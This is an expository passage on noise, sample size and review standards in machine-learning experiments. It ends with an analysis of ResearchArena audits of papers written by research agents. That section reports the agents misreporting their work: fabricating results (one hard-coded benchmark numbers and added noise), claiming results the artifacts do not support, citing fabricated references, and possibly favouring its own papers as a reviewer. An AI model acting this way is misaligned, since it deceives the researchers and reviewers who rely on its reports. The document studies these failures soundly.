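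Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) can be much less stable. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned the same models five times with different seeds and measured how harmful their answers became. In the most extreme case, one small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. All the fine-tuned models were still substantially more harmful than the originals. A single run would therefore have been enough to show that fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but not to compare two fine-tuning datasets whose scores differed by a few hundredths.

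*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports less noise for a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points over three seeds. However, the seed did not affect how the training examples were shuffled, so every run used the same order. The figures are therefore a lower bound on the noise, although varying the order may have added little if the pretraining result above also applies here.

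Borrowing a noise estimate from another dataset is risky. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports results for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned with ten seeds on each of several datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy was 14 points on one dataset and 2 points on another, so an agent that applied the second figure to the first dataset would underestimate the noise about sixfold. On the second dataset, recall (the share of positive cases found) still had a standard deviation of 26 points. Noise can also vary with the training data. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) reports four runs of a 42-million-parameter model in which the spread on one benchmark was about 29% of the average score with one training corpus, but under 2% with others.

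### Choice of datasets

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) looked at how the choice of test tasks affects which model comes first. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and recalculated the ranking for every possible subset of tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of those subsets gave a different top three.

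Model rankings also varied with the task in image recognition. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models on 19 tasks and compared the ranking on each task with the ranking on all of them. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.6, and on some tasks the correlation was negative. The benchmark's three groups of tasks (ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and questions about the layout of a scene) each had a different winner. On another benchmark, for models that process long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they listed separately.

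Some of these changes in ranking are probably noise. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, and when scores are close, small random differences can change which model ranks first. Counting distinct rankings can't separate this noise from real differences in how well the models suit each task.

Henderson and colleagues compared four algorithms on four simulated robots, with five seeds each, and found a reversal in ranking too large to explain by chance. DDPG was the best of the four on one robot and the worst on the other three, and TRPO's ranks were the reverse. The 95% intervals for the two algorithms did not overlap on any of the robots.

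### Models and scale

The Transformer is the standard design for language models, and researchers have proposed many modifications to it. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested more than 40 of them in one codebase and found that few helped. Their baseline model had 223 million parameters. They pretrained each version on the same text and tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately on translation. They also repeated the first eighth of pretraining five times to measure the noise.

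The modifications that did help were mostly ones that made the model larger or slower, ones that researchers had originally developed in the same codebase, or minor changes such as a different activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input). Some results depended on the task. For example, a modification called transparent attention scored slightly above the baseline on translation (26.8 against 26.6) but far below it on summarisation (10.4 against 17.8).

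A retest like this can fail because the new implementation is wrong. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also kept the training settings fixed, which favours the baseline if those settings suit it best. They tried 25 other configurations for one modification, the Universal Transformer, and its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182. They argued that a really useful change should work without special tuning. That is a reasonable standard for someone who wants an easy improvement, but a strict test of whether an idea has any merit.

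*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 19 modifications, nearly all of them newer, and a baseline of 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and they ran most modifications only once. After correcting for the number of tests, they found two modifications significantly better than the baseline and five significantly worse.

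Even those two gains are less certain than the corrected p-values suggest, because the calculation treats the noise level as known, although it was estimated from only three runs. The HybridNorm gain comes from a single run, and a t-test that allows for this uncertainty gives a p-value of about 0.11 before correction. The Softpick gain has better evidence, with three runs and an uncorrected p-value of 0.005.

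Zhao and colleagues then trained 12 of the modifications at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down for three of them, including HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds they tried. No number of repeats at the smaller size would have revealed that failure.

But the larger models provide evidence against the paper's title. All seven promising modifications that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Two of the seven had been indistinguishable from the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of them had the largest gain in the larger models. The larger baseline had only one run, and an unlucky run would inflate all seven gains. But if seed noise is similar at both sizes, that run would have to score more than four standard deviations below average to explain even the smallest gain. The smaller experiment probably found no significant improvement from these two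 modifications because its precision was limited.

Research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, has a similar history. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They counted an optimizer as twice as fast if it reached the same loss as AdamW with half as much training text.

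Much of the claimed advantage came from weak baselines. Several papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Wen and colleagues showed that changing the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast at 100 million parameters. When they tuned every optimizer separately, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best optimizers' speed-up also shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved accuracy on other tests. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best new optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but that is well beyond the sizes they trained.

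The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best with up to about four times the amount conventionally considered efficient for a model's size, but two other optimizers did better at eight times. A paper that tested one model size with one amount of text could have found a different optimizer to be best.

### The largest source in each setting

Within a single dataset, the studies disagree about whether test items or seeds cause more noise. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, test items caused more. But *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning a language model, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from the sample of test questions. The researchers had previously ranked training recipes by single runs, and they concluded that the differences they had reported were too small for their measurements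 to resolve.

Both findings can be right, because a larger test set reduces only the variation from test items, and unstable training increases only the variation from seeds. The least stable RoBERTa runs are an extreme case. At 70% accuracy, test items would cause a standard deviation of 14 points only if the test set had about 11 items, so seeds must have been by far the larger source of variation on any test set of normal size.

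On the simulated robots, the comparison between DDPG and TRPO depended more on the choice of robot than on the seed. In pretraining, model size could matter more than the seed. The gain from one combination of Transformer modifications went from 0.3 to 1.7 points between model sizes, while the seed noise was about 0.2. In the optimizer comparisons, tuning the baseline had the largest effect. That effect isn't one of the variance components, and averaging doesn't remove it.

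It is also unclear whether gains grow or shrink with scale. The optimizers' advantage shrank as models grew, whereas six of Zhao and colleagues' seven surviving gains were larger at 3 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion, and the seventh stayed about the same. One study measured training speed and the other accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues tested only two sizes. Still, an agent cannot assume that the gain on a small model is an upper or lower limit on the gain on a large one.

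Researchers also disagree about how to tune fairly. Narang et al. and Zhao et al. deliberately gave every modification the same settings. Wen et al. found that even similar optimizers need very different settings, so sharing them can produce an arbitrary ranking. Shared settings can miss a good idea that needs different ones, while tuning each method separately requires far more runs.

Careful tuning does not guarantee agreement either. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared a similar set of optimizers by training about 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters. It found that MARS, a refinement of AdamW, outperformed Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update of its parameters. Semenov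 and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of roughly 20,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Semenov and colleagues' own results support this explanation, since MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and much better with larger ones. At 720 million parameters, however, they used batches of a million tokens and MARS still outperformed Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute that result to differences in how the two groups tuned the learning rate.

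## What human papers are asked to test, and what they do test

Human researchers face the same variation in results and usually the same shortage of computing time. The leading machine-learning conferences and journals have written rules for handling this variation, but the rules mostly concern disclosure and leave the size of the experiment to authors and reviewers.

### Written rules

NeurIPS, one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. Three of the 16 questions in the 2026 version relate to the size of an experiment. The first asks whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, including in "how much the results can be expected to generalize". The question on limitations asks authors to reflect on the scope of their claims, for example if they tested the approach on only a few datasets or in a few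 runs. The question on statistical significance asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind the main claims.

Authors may answer "no", which is generally not grounds for rejection, and the checklist gives heavy computing requirements as an example of a proper justification for leaving out error bars. NeurIPS already had the same policy in 2022. NeurIPS also promises that reviewers will not penalise authors for honesty about limitations.

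The guidance on error bars is more exacting. Authors should state which source of variation the bars cover, such as the starting values or the split into training and test data, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. With five seeds, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error, so a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the noise. NeurIPS accepts bars of one standard error. If two methods have equal bars of this kind that just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.16, so a difference can be well short of significance even when the bars don't overlap.

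Suppose the agent in the bank example submits its ten-seed experiment to NeurIPS. It can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about error bars, because its standard error is correct for variation between seeds, though far too small for a claim about language models in general. The problem of using a single dataset can come up only under the questions on claims and limitations, and only if the author or a reviewer notices that the claim is too broad.

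Some researchers think the statistical questions already go too far. The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces how a single line about error bars in the 2021 checklist grew into a longer set of demands from 2023. He thinks the original question was reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable or varies wildly. He expects stable results when someone trains a classifier, and wildly variable ones in reinforcement learning on simulated robots. He sees the additions as statisticians' habits imposed on a field that has done better without them. A significance test can become a ritual, but classifiers are not always as stable as Recht expects. The accuracy of RoBERTa, for example, had a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds on one dataset.

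ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on natural language processing, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. The checklist's question about limitations mentions testing on few languages as well as few datasets and few runs. Authors should state whether each number comes from a single run, an average or the best of several seeds. They should also give the number of test items, because a small difference in accuracy may be significant on a large test set but not on a small one.

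Both checklists include questions about computing time that could help a reader judge selection effects. ACL Rolling Review asks for the total across all experiments, including those that didn't lead to the final results, and NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the project took more computing than the experiments reported in the paper. A paper's best result deserves more suspicion if the paper reports ten runs but the project took a thousand.

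The other two leading conferences leave more to reviewers' judgment. ICML suggests that reviewers check whether the experiments test the hypotheses and whether the empirical claims follow from the results. Its six-point scale gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness that a weak accept can have, and "weak evaluation" as an example of a reason to reject, but sets no numerical threshold for either. ICLR asks reviewers whether the paper supports its claims, which includes whether the results are correct and scientifically rigorous.

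The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is the most explicit about what to do when the evidence is too narrow. Its *Acceptance Criteria* says authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by either running more experiments or reducing the claims. The agent with the bank experiment could do about a thousand paired runs, or change its title to refer to one model and one bank's complaints. The narrower paper would still have to be interesting, but TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* requires only that at least some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings.

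These conference and journal rules set no minimum number of datasets, models or seeds. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams complain that many venues have no requirements or guidance on sample size, so papers use widely varying numbers or don't report them. Under an older checklist, McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, papers should report the exact number of training and evaluation runs, along with an average and a measure of variation. This addresses the missing numbers, but papers can still use too few runs.

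A minimum number of seeds and datasets for all papers would be hard to choose. The bank example needed a dozen seeds for a claim about one model on one dataset and about a thousand paired runs for the general claim, so a rule of five seeds and three datasets would suit neither. REFORMS distinguishes claims about one learned model from claims about a learning algorithm, which is a better starting point. The conference checklists leave this distinction implicit.

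### Planning the sample size

Another option is to have authors justify their number of repetitions instead of setting a minimum. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends such a justification, for instance a power analysis or adding runs until the summary statistics stabilize. Adding runs is safe only if the researcher stops when the estimate is precise enough, because stopping when the gain becomes statistically significant produces too many false positives.

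In medicine, researchers planning a clinical trial usually calculate how many patients they need before they recruit any, often aiming for 80% or 90% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter to patients. Many psychology journals also expect authors to justify their sample sizes. A power calculation requires researchers to decide in advance what size of effect would be worth finding, a question the machine-learning checklists don't include.

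Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that AI researchers have less excuse for small samples than psychologists or doctors, because most AI experiments need no volunteers. The argument is strong for test items, which are often cheap, but weaker for training runs. Even Zhao and colleagues, who studied whether findings transfer, trained their baseline only once at 3 billion parameters.

They also want AI venues to require preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis and planned experiments before running them. No AI venue currently requires it, according to their paper, although NeurIPS hosted workshops on the practice in 2020 and 2021. Preregistration would show readers whether an author chose the datasets before or after seeing the results, which error bars can't show.

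Researchers may know a convention about power and still not follow it. Psychologists had known the convention of 80% power for decades when a large collaboration repeated 100 of their studies with high-powered designs. As Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount, only 36% of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction as the original. Medicine and psychology have a clearer standard than machine learning, but their published papers are not necessarily better.

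### What reviewers expect

The rules contain no numbers, so reviewers rely on what they are used to seeing. They commonly expect several datasets, more than one family or size of model, recent baselines, and ablations, which remove one part of a method to test whether it contributes anything.

ICLR publishes two reviews from past conferences as models of good reviewing, and both reflect these expectations. The more favourable one concerns a reinforcement-learning paper that tested the value of its improvements in a single simulated environment, a double pendulum. The reviewer wanted the same comparison in several environments, and also asked how performance changed with the method's main parameter and how long the method took compared with competing methods.

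The other review recommends rejecting a paper that used three environments (the control problems Mountain Car and Acrobot, and the video game Pong). The reviewer asked why there were so few runs on Mountain Car and complained that most of the results were not statistically significant. The reviewer also objected that all the methods in one experiment shared a step size, which may simply have suited the new method. The reviewer did not treat the use of three environments as making up for too few runs, and statistically it does not. Wen and colleagues and Narang and colleagues also disagree about shared settings.

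ACL Rolling Review's list of common problems in reviews, collected from past conferences, includes the complaint that a paper could have included some extra experiment. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers that a paper needs only enough evidence for the claim it makes, and that they should present requests for more as suggestions unless they can explain why the claim depends on them. It also tells them not to fault a paper for testing only on a language other than English, since papers that test only on English have the same limitation. It discourages them from demanding comparisons with closed commercial models when those comparisons have no direct bearing on the claim.

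ICLR lets reviewers ask for additional experiments only if the experiments are limited and more thoroughly validate results already in the submission. A reviewer who thinks a one-dataset paper needs ten more datasets is therefore expected to recommend rejection or a narrower claim rather than request a new study during the discussion period.

These expectations are cruder than the statistical argument. A reviewer who counts datasets may accept three that closely resemble each other, or three that the author picked because the method works on them. The reviewer may also reject a sound existence claim because it rests on a single case. Zhang and colleagues apply the same expectations to agents when they call agents' papers underpowered in the broad sense.

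ICLR and ACL Rolling Review both tell reviewers that a paper need not beat the state of the art, but claims to have done so are everywhere in AI research. *Position* (Oh, 2026) complains about this, arguing that calling a method state-of-the-art implies that it meaningfully outperforms the alternatives, whereas the usual evidence is a higher average score on a benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues' work on the choice of test tasks supports this argument.

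### Different standards for different papers

The appropriate evidence varies by subfield. In robotics, simulations are easy to run but may differ from the physical world in ways that matter. CoRL's *instruction for reviewers*, from a leading conference on robot learning, calls tests on real hardware the strongest evidence reviewers can ask for when a method targets physical robots. A reader may learn more about whether a method transfers to real robots from one such test than from another hundred simulated runs. In language research, the obvious question about scope is often which languages the researchers tested, while in reinforcement learning it is how many environments and seeds they used.

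NeurIPS now also has different criteria for different types of contribution. For its 2026 conference, authors choose one of five types when they submit:

- Most papers are of the general type, and reviewers ask whether theoretical analysis or experiments support the claims well.
- Theory papers need no experiments at all. If they do include some, the purpose can be to study the formal result, and the authors don't have to beat the best existing method or use the largest datasets.
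- Use-inspired papers address a real application, and reviewers should expect datasets from outside the standard benchmarks.
- Concept and feasibility papers present an idea too big for one paper to validate. Their claims still need strong support.
- Negative-results papers need a deeper analysis than the observation that some experiment did not work. The result must also be surprising and matter to the field.

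An agent that tested ten methods with one run each and found no improvement would not meet the last standard. It would have to use careful experiments, a proof or both to explain why the methods failed, and show that people had good reason to expect them to work. This requirement is sensible because a small experiment can easily miss a real gain.

Workshops, which are smaller meetings usually attached to a conference, accept less complete work. NeurIPS contrasts its concept and feasibility papers with workshop submissions, whose ideas may be only partially supported or still in progress. Workshops still have standards. The reviewer guidelines for a 2026 workshop on where large language models need to improve direct reviewers to consider whether evidence supports the conclusions and how thoroughly a paper investigates the failure it reports. An agent's paper could reasonably pass review at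 a workshop and fail at the main conference with the same experiments, so workshop acceptance is little indication of whether its evidence meets the higher standard.

### What papers report

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many machine-learning papers include error bars or significance tests, or how many datasets and models a typical paper uses. The available evidence is older or covers only a narrow field.

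NeurIPS collected answers to a reproducibility checklist for every paper submitted in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which reports on the exercise, found that for many of the questions, papers with a "yes" answer were more likely to be accepted. Careful researchers may both report error bars and do better research, so this doesn't show that adding error bars gets a paper accepted. The answers were also self-reported, and a "yes" to a question about clearly defined error bars could describe bars from three runs or thirty. Among reviewers, 34% said the answers were useful for evaluating the submission.

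The best figures on the number of runs come from reinforcement learning, where most papers used three or five runs per game, far fewer than Agarwal and colleagues found necessary. The closest figure for test sets is Card and colleagues' estimate that under half of the claimed improvements they collected came from adequately powered comparisons. Both findings predate today's language models, and neither covers the number of datasets or models used to support a claim.

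More recent evidence suggests that reporting is still patchy. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) observes that many recent papers average over several seeds but don't report the variance. An average is better than a single run, but without the variance a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is larger than the noise. The same paper mentions a study of 114 machine-learning projects on GitHub, which found more than 400 software tests that failed when the seed changed.

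Factory camera systems that inspect the soldering on circuit boards often flag good boards as defective. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) found four peer-reviewed papers that used machine learning to reduce these false alarms. None showed results from more than one run, none published its data or code, and each relied on one or two datasets. Pfab and Rothering also assessed a wider group of eight papers on machine learning in the same kind of production and marked single runs as a weakness in all of them, with a reservation in three cases.

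One of the four papers used 7,768 images of good components and 90 of defective ones. If a fifth of the images were set aside for testing, the test set would contain 18 defects, and each additional miss would raise the miss rate by more than five percentage points. Twelve papers from one branch of manufacturing can't establish how common underpowered experiments are in machine learning as a whole. They do show that peer reviewers sometimes accept experiments with one run and one small dataset, the same faults that critics find in agents' papers.

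The number of datasets is even harder to establish. The 2012 plea for neutral comparison studies gave an upper range of 10 or 15, but this applied to studies meant only to compare methods. A paper that proposes a new method may well use fewer, and the range doesn't apply to language models, where a single benchmark can contain dozens of tasks.

### Questionable research practices

Counting the runs and datasets in published papers also misses whatever the authors left out. Questionable research practices are choices, some of them accidental, that make a result look better than it is without amounting to fraud. Many involve running more experiments than the paper reports, so a paper's experiments can look adequate in size because the author did not report the rest.

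A researcher may train the new method with five seeds and report the best run, but report the average for the baseline. With the seed noise from the bank example, this would produce an apparent gain of about half a point even if the new method were no better than the baseline. The true average gain in that example is no larger. Reporting the best run for both methods would remove most of this advantage if they were equally noisy, but would otherwise favour the noisier one.

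A researcher can also choose which datasets to report, for example by testing on eight tasks and presenting the four on which the new method did best, or by leaving out a benchmark on which it failed. In Dehghani and colleagues' recalculation of SuperGLUE, an author could have put any of six models first by choosing four of the eight tasks after seeing the scores. Testing on more datasets protects against this only if the author reports all of them.

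Researchers may also tune their own method more than the baseline, as happened with the AdamW settings in several optimizer papers, or describe a gain on one set of arithmetic puzzles as an improvement in "reasoning". Critics object to the second practice, overclaiming, in agents' papers. It requires no hidden runs, so a reader can detect it by comparing the title with the list of datasets.

Readers can't tell from published papers how often researchers select seeds or tasks, because the papers leave out the discarded runs. An agent's runs can be easier to check if its operator keeps complete logs, so reviewers might find this selection more often among agents simply because they can check for it.

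### "Human papers are no better"

Defenders of automated research can fairly reply that human researchers also publish single runs, use test sets too small for the gains they claim, and draw general conclusions from a few benchmarks. Anyone who dismisses an agent's reinforcement-learning paper for having only three runs would also have to dismiss much of the human literature that Agarwal and colleagues examined, to be consistent.

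The reply is much less useful as a defence of any particular finding. A test on one dataset with one model is weak support for a general claim, whether a person or an automated system runs it. Other people have drawn equally weak conclusions, and there is the same reason to doubt those.

People who give this reply often also claim that agents' papers are underpowered no more often than human ones. The figures above can't show whether this is true, because each covers only test items or only runs, while Zhang and colleagues' label for agents' papers is much broader. A human paper with ten datasets and one seed could count as underpowered under one of these definitions but not another.

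A fair comparison would have to judge human and agent papers by the same rubric, preferably with readers who didn't know which were which. ResearchArena, covered in the next section, includes ICLR papers for comparison. A rubric suited to this question would record the number of test items, seeds, datasets and models separately from the breadth of the claim, so that a small study presented as a pilot would not count as overclaiming.

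The choice of human papers matters as much as the rubric. Some accepted conference papers contain experiments that reviewers asked for. Comparing accepted papers with an agent's first drafts shows whether the agent's output is ready to publish, but not whether the agent plans experiments worse than a human researcher at the same stage. That would require human drafts, or at least a sample that includes rejected submissions. The comparison would also have to exclude theory papers and match workshop papers with workshop papers.

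Such a study could easily be underpowered itself. If 60% of agents' papers and 40% of human papers were too narrow for their claims, researchers would need about 97 papers from each group to detect the difference with 80% power. If the rates were 50% and 40%, they would need nearly 390 from each. If a comparison of a few dozen papers found no significant difference, that would be poor evidence that human papers are no better.

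Unsupported conclusions would still be a problem if they were equally common in agent and human papers. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams give figures in which annual publications in information and computer science rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, from about 476,000 to 819,000. If agents add many more papers with the same share of unsupported conclusions, a reader who picks one at random is no worse off, but reviewers and replicators have many more weak findings to check. There would also be more sound findings, so whether this is a net loss depends on how easily people can tell the two apart.

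A human team may also have had a hundred times the agent's computing time. In that case, a difference in the number of datasets would be weak evidence about the judgement of either. If both had the same small number of runs, it would be more informative to compare whether they used them for repeats or for more datasets and models.

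## Audits of large sets of agent-written papers

The most direct count of underpowered papers by research agents comes from ResearchArena, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026. They gave three commercial agents the same 13 computer science topics, and each agent wrote three papers per topic, for a total of 117 papers. The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Eight topics, such as computer vision and generative models, required a GPU, while the other five, such as compiler optimization, needed only CPUs.

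Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of review. First, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer, scored every paper from 0 to 10 after reading only the manuscript. The three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, with access to its artifacts (the code, logs and result files behind it). Finally, two of the researchers together inspected each paper, its artifacts and the earlier reviews. The figures on underpowered experiments come from this human inspection.

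### How many papers were underpowered

Zhang and colleagues used "underpowered" broadly, to cover both papers with too few datasets, model sizes or seeds and self-described pilot or feasibility studies. By this standard, 58 of the 117 papers (49.6%) were underpowered.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Results or settings differ from the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
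| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments differ from the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

The rate was 56% on the GPU topics and 40% on the others. The GPU topics are more typical of machine learning, so 56% is probably the better estimate for the field, although the gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.10).

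In one of its underpowered papers, Codex tested whether "corruption-family text residuals" help CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. The method adjusts the descriptions to the type of damage in an image, such as blur or noise. Codex tested one version of CLIP, without changing its parameters, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reported a negative result.

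CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so Codex could measure the adjustment's effect on that model and dataset quite precisely. The adjustment might still help with larger photographs or another version of CLIP. The paper's subtitle names the dataset, so a careful reader can see which images the evidence covers.

### Narrow tests and fabricated results

Codex fabricated far less than the other two agents, and Zhang and colleagues think this is partly because it attempted less. It planned about six experiments per paper, roughly half as many as Claude Code, and an agent that plans fewer experiments has fewer failures to cover up. By contrast, one of Claude Code's papers on compilers reports results for 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts support only 20.

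Three agents are too few to establish a general trade-off between fabrication and narrow tests. Kimi Code was the worst on both. It planned the most experiments and spent the least time on each paper, and in one case it wrote benchmark results into the code as constants and added noise to them to generate the reported measurements. The trade-off appears only between Codex and Claude Code, and even there the difference in fabrication is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.003) but the difference in underpowered papers is not.

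### How far to trust the rates

Claude Code wrote 10 underpowered papers out of 39, and Codex wrote 16 out of 39. If both agents had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 146 papers from each agent to detect a real gap of 15 percentage points with 80% power. Kimi Code's rate is much too high for chance to explain.

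These calculations treat the 39 papers as independent, but an agent's three papers on one topic can be very similar. For instance, Claude Code wrote two papers on compiler optimization that both propose a method called ShapleyPass. The 95% interval for Codex is already 27% to 57% under this assumption, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Self-described pilots may account for most of the gap between Codex and Claude Code. Seven of Codex's 39 titles contain "pilot" or "feasibility", compared with one of Kimi Code's and none of Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues do not give the reason for each flag, but if they flagged all seven, they flagged 9 of Codex's other 32 papers, or 28%, about the same as Claude Code's rate. Some of the seven would have been flagged for other reasons. One is a 12-item benchmark, on which a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 28 points.

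Whether a paper has too few experiments depends on what readers expect from that type of paper. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers and Codex in 13%. Showing that a new method works usually takes more datasets and baselines than answering a narrow empirical question, so Kimi Code's papers often had a higher standard to meet. Two researchers also judged each paper jointly, so they could not measure how often independent readers would agree on the label.

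Some of the narrowness came from the agents' instructions. Besides the advice to shrink over-budget plans, the machine-learning planning guidelines included an instruction to use the same fixed random seed for the new method and every baseline. An agent that followed this advice could end up with one seed and one small model, and Zhang and colleagues could flag its paper for both. The reviewer guidelines, however, included a check for results from several seeds.

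The instructions also told agents to test on multiple datasets if they claimed generalization, to avoid relying on a single data split, and not to drop planned experiments once the runs had started, so a paper that drew a general conclusion from one dataset went against them. The rates therefore describe these agents under mixed instructions, and they might well differ if ResearchArena asked for five seeds.

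ResearchArena also can't show whether agents write underpowered papers more often than people do. It included 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, but only the manuscript-only reviewer scored them. Nobody inspected their artifacts or applied the "underpowered" label to them.

### Reviews that see only the manuscript

The manuscript-only reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between the averages it gave rejected ICLR papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). Codex's papers averaged 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24. When the agents reviewed the same papers with access to the artifacts, the averages fell to 4.60 for Claude Code, 4.51 for Codex and 3.38 for Kimi Code. In these reviews, experimental rigor scored lowest of the nine aspects for all three authoring agents.

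The first set of scores is less impressive because the automatic reviewer was poor at telling good human papers from bad ones. ICLR's human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, but the automatic reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues also read its written verdicts and found that it would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected, 41% of Claude Code's papers and 13% of Codex's.

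The automatic Stanford reviewer seems to score agent-written papers especially generously. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Analemma that wrote 166 papers on AI without human help. The Stanford reviewer gave these papers an average of 5.00, and human volunteers gave them 3.23. For the ICLR papers, the automatic and human averages are nearly the same, at about 5.4 and 5.5, when accepted and rejected papers are weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. The volunteers worked under different instructions from ICLR's reviewers and could inspect the artifacts, which may explain part of the gap.

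Zhang and colleagues argue that manuscript-only review systematically favours papers with an honest but narrow framing. A reviewer with only the text can check whether the conclusions fit the experiments as described. An agent that calls its study a pilot, claims little and lists its limitations will pass that check, however little it tested. The agents had a reason to write this way, because their writing guidelines stated that reviewers reward honesty about limitations.

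The 12-item benchmark is the clearest example. The manuscript-only reviewer gave it 6.30, the joint highest score of all 117 papers, while the reviewers who had the artifacts gave it 4.67. Four of Codex's papers scored at least 6 on the manuscript alone. Two of them have "pilot" in the title, and a third is a case study of a failed attempt to build a benchmark.

Honest framing can help a very small study score well, but it often doesn't. Codex's seven pilot and feasibility papers averaged 4.6 from the manuscript-only reviewer, compared with 5.0 for its other papers. The three high-scoring examples were also all about datasets and benchmarks, the topic on which this reviewer scored the agents highest overall.

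Giving such papers high scores may be reasonable, since a modest claim needs less evidence under ACL Rolling Review's standard. But a high score does not show that the agent tested its idea widely.

Reviewers with access to the artifacts are stricter, but they still disagree. As reviewers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to how strict each reviewer is overall and see little favouritism. But Codex scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's (3.9 against 2.9), while the other two reviewers both scored Claude Code's higher by at least half a point. Codex may favour its own work, or it may value small controlled studies more. Either way, the near tie between Codex and Claude Code in these reviews depends on which agents did the reviewing.

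In the same reviews, none of the 117 papers reached the average score of 8 required for acceptance. The highest average was 6.00. Since no human-written papers went through this process, it is unclear how many accepted ICLR papers would have reached 8.

### Whether more computing power would help

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a shortage of computing power explains narrow experiments, and concluded that the bottleneck is instead Codex's ability to design experiments. In the main study, each agent had a single A6000 GPU. The researchers then had Codex write three new papers on each of the eight GPU topics, using eight H100s, which are much faster. The mean score from the reviews with artifacts was 4.50 with the A6000 and 4.26 with the H100s.

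The scores rose on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four, so the overall fall could be due to chance. A large improvement is unlikely, however, because the 95% interval for the change, calculated from the topic averages, runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.2.

This only partly supports the conclusion, because the rerun measured review scores, not scope. The reviewers also scored novelty, clarity and references, which faster hardware does not improve. Codex might have used twice as many datasets and still received the same score for an unoriginal idea. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the new papers were underpowered, which would settle the matter.

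Zhang and colleagues also tested only Codex, the agent that planned the fewest experiments and so had the least use for extra GPUs. Claude Code or Kimi Code might have responded differently. It is also unclear how much more computing Codex had, because they say they matched the budget to the earlier runs but do not define the budget. Codex had far more computing power than before if they matched hours, but about the same amount if they matched total computing.

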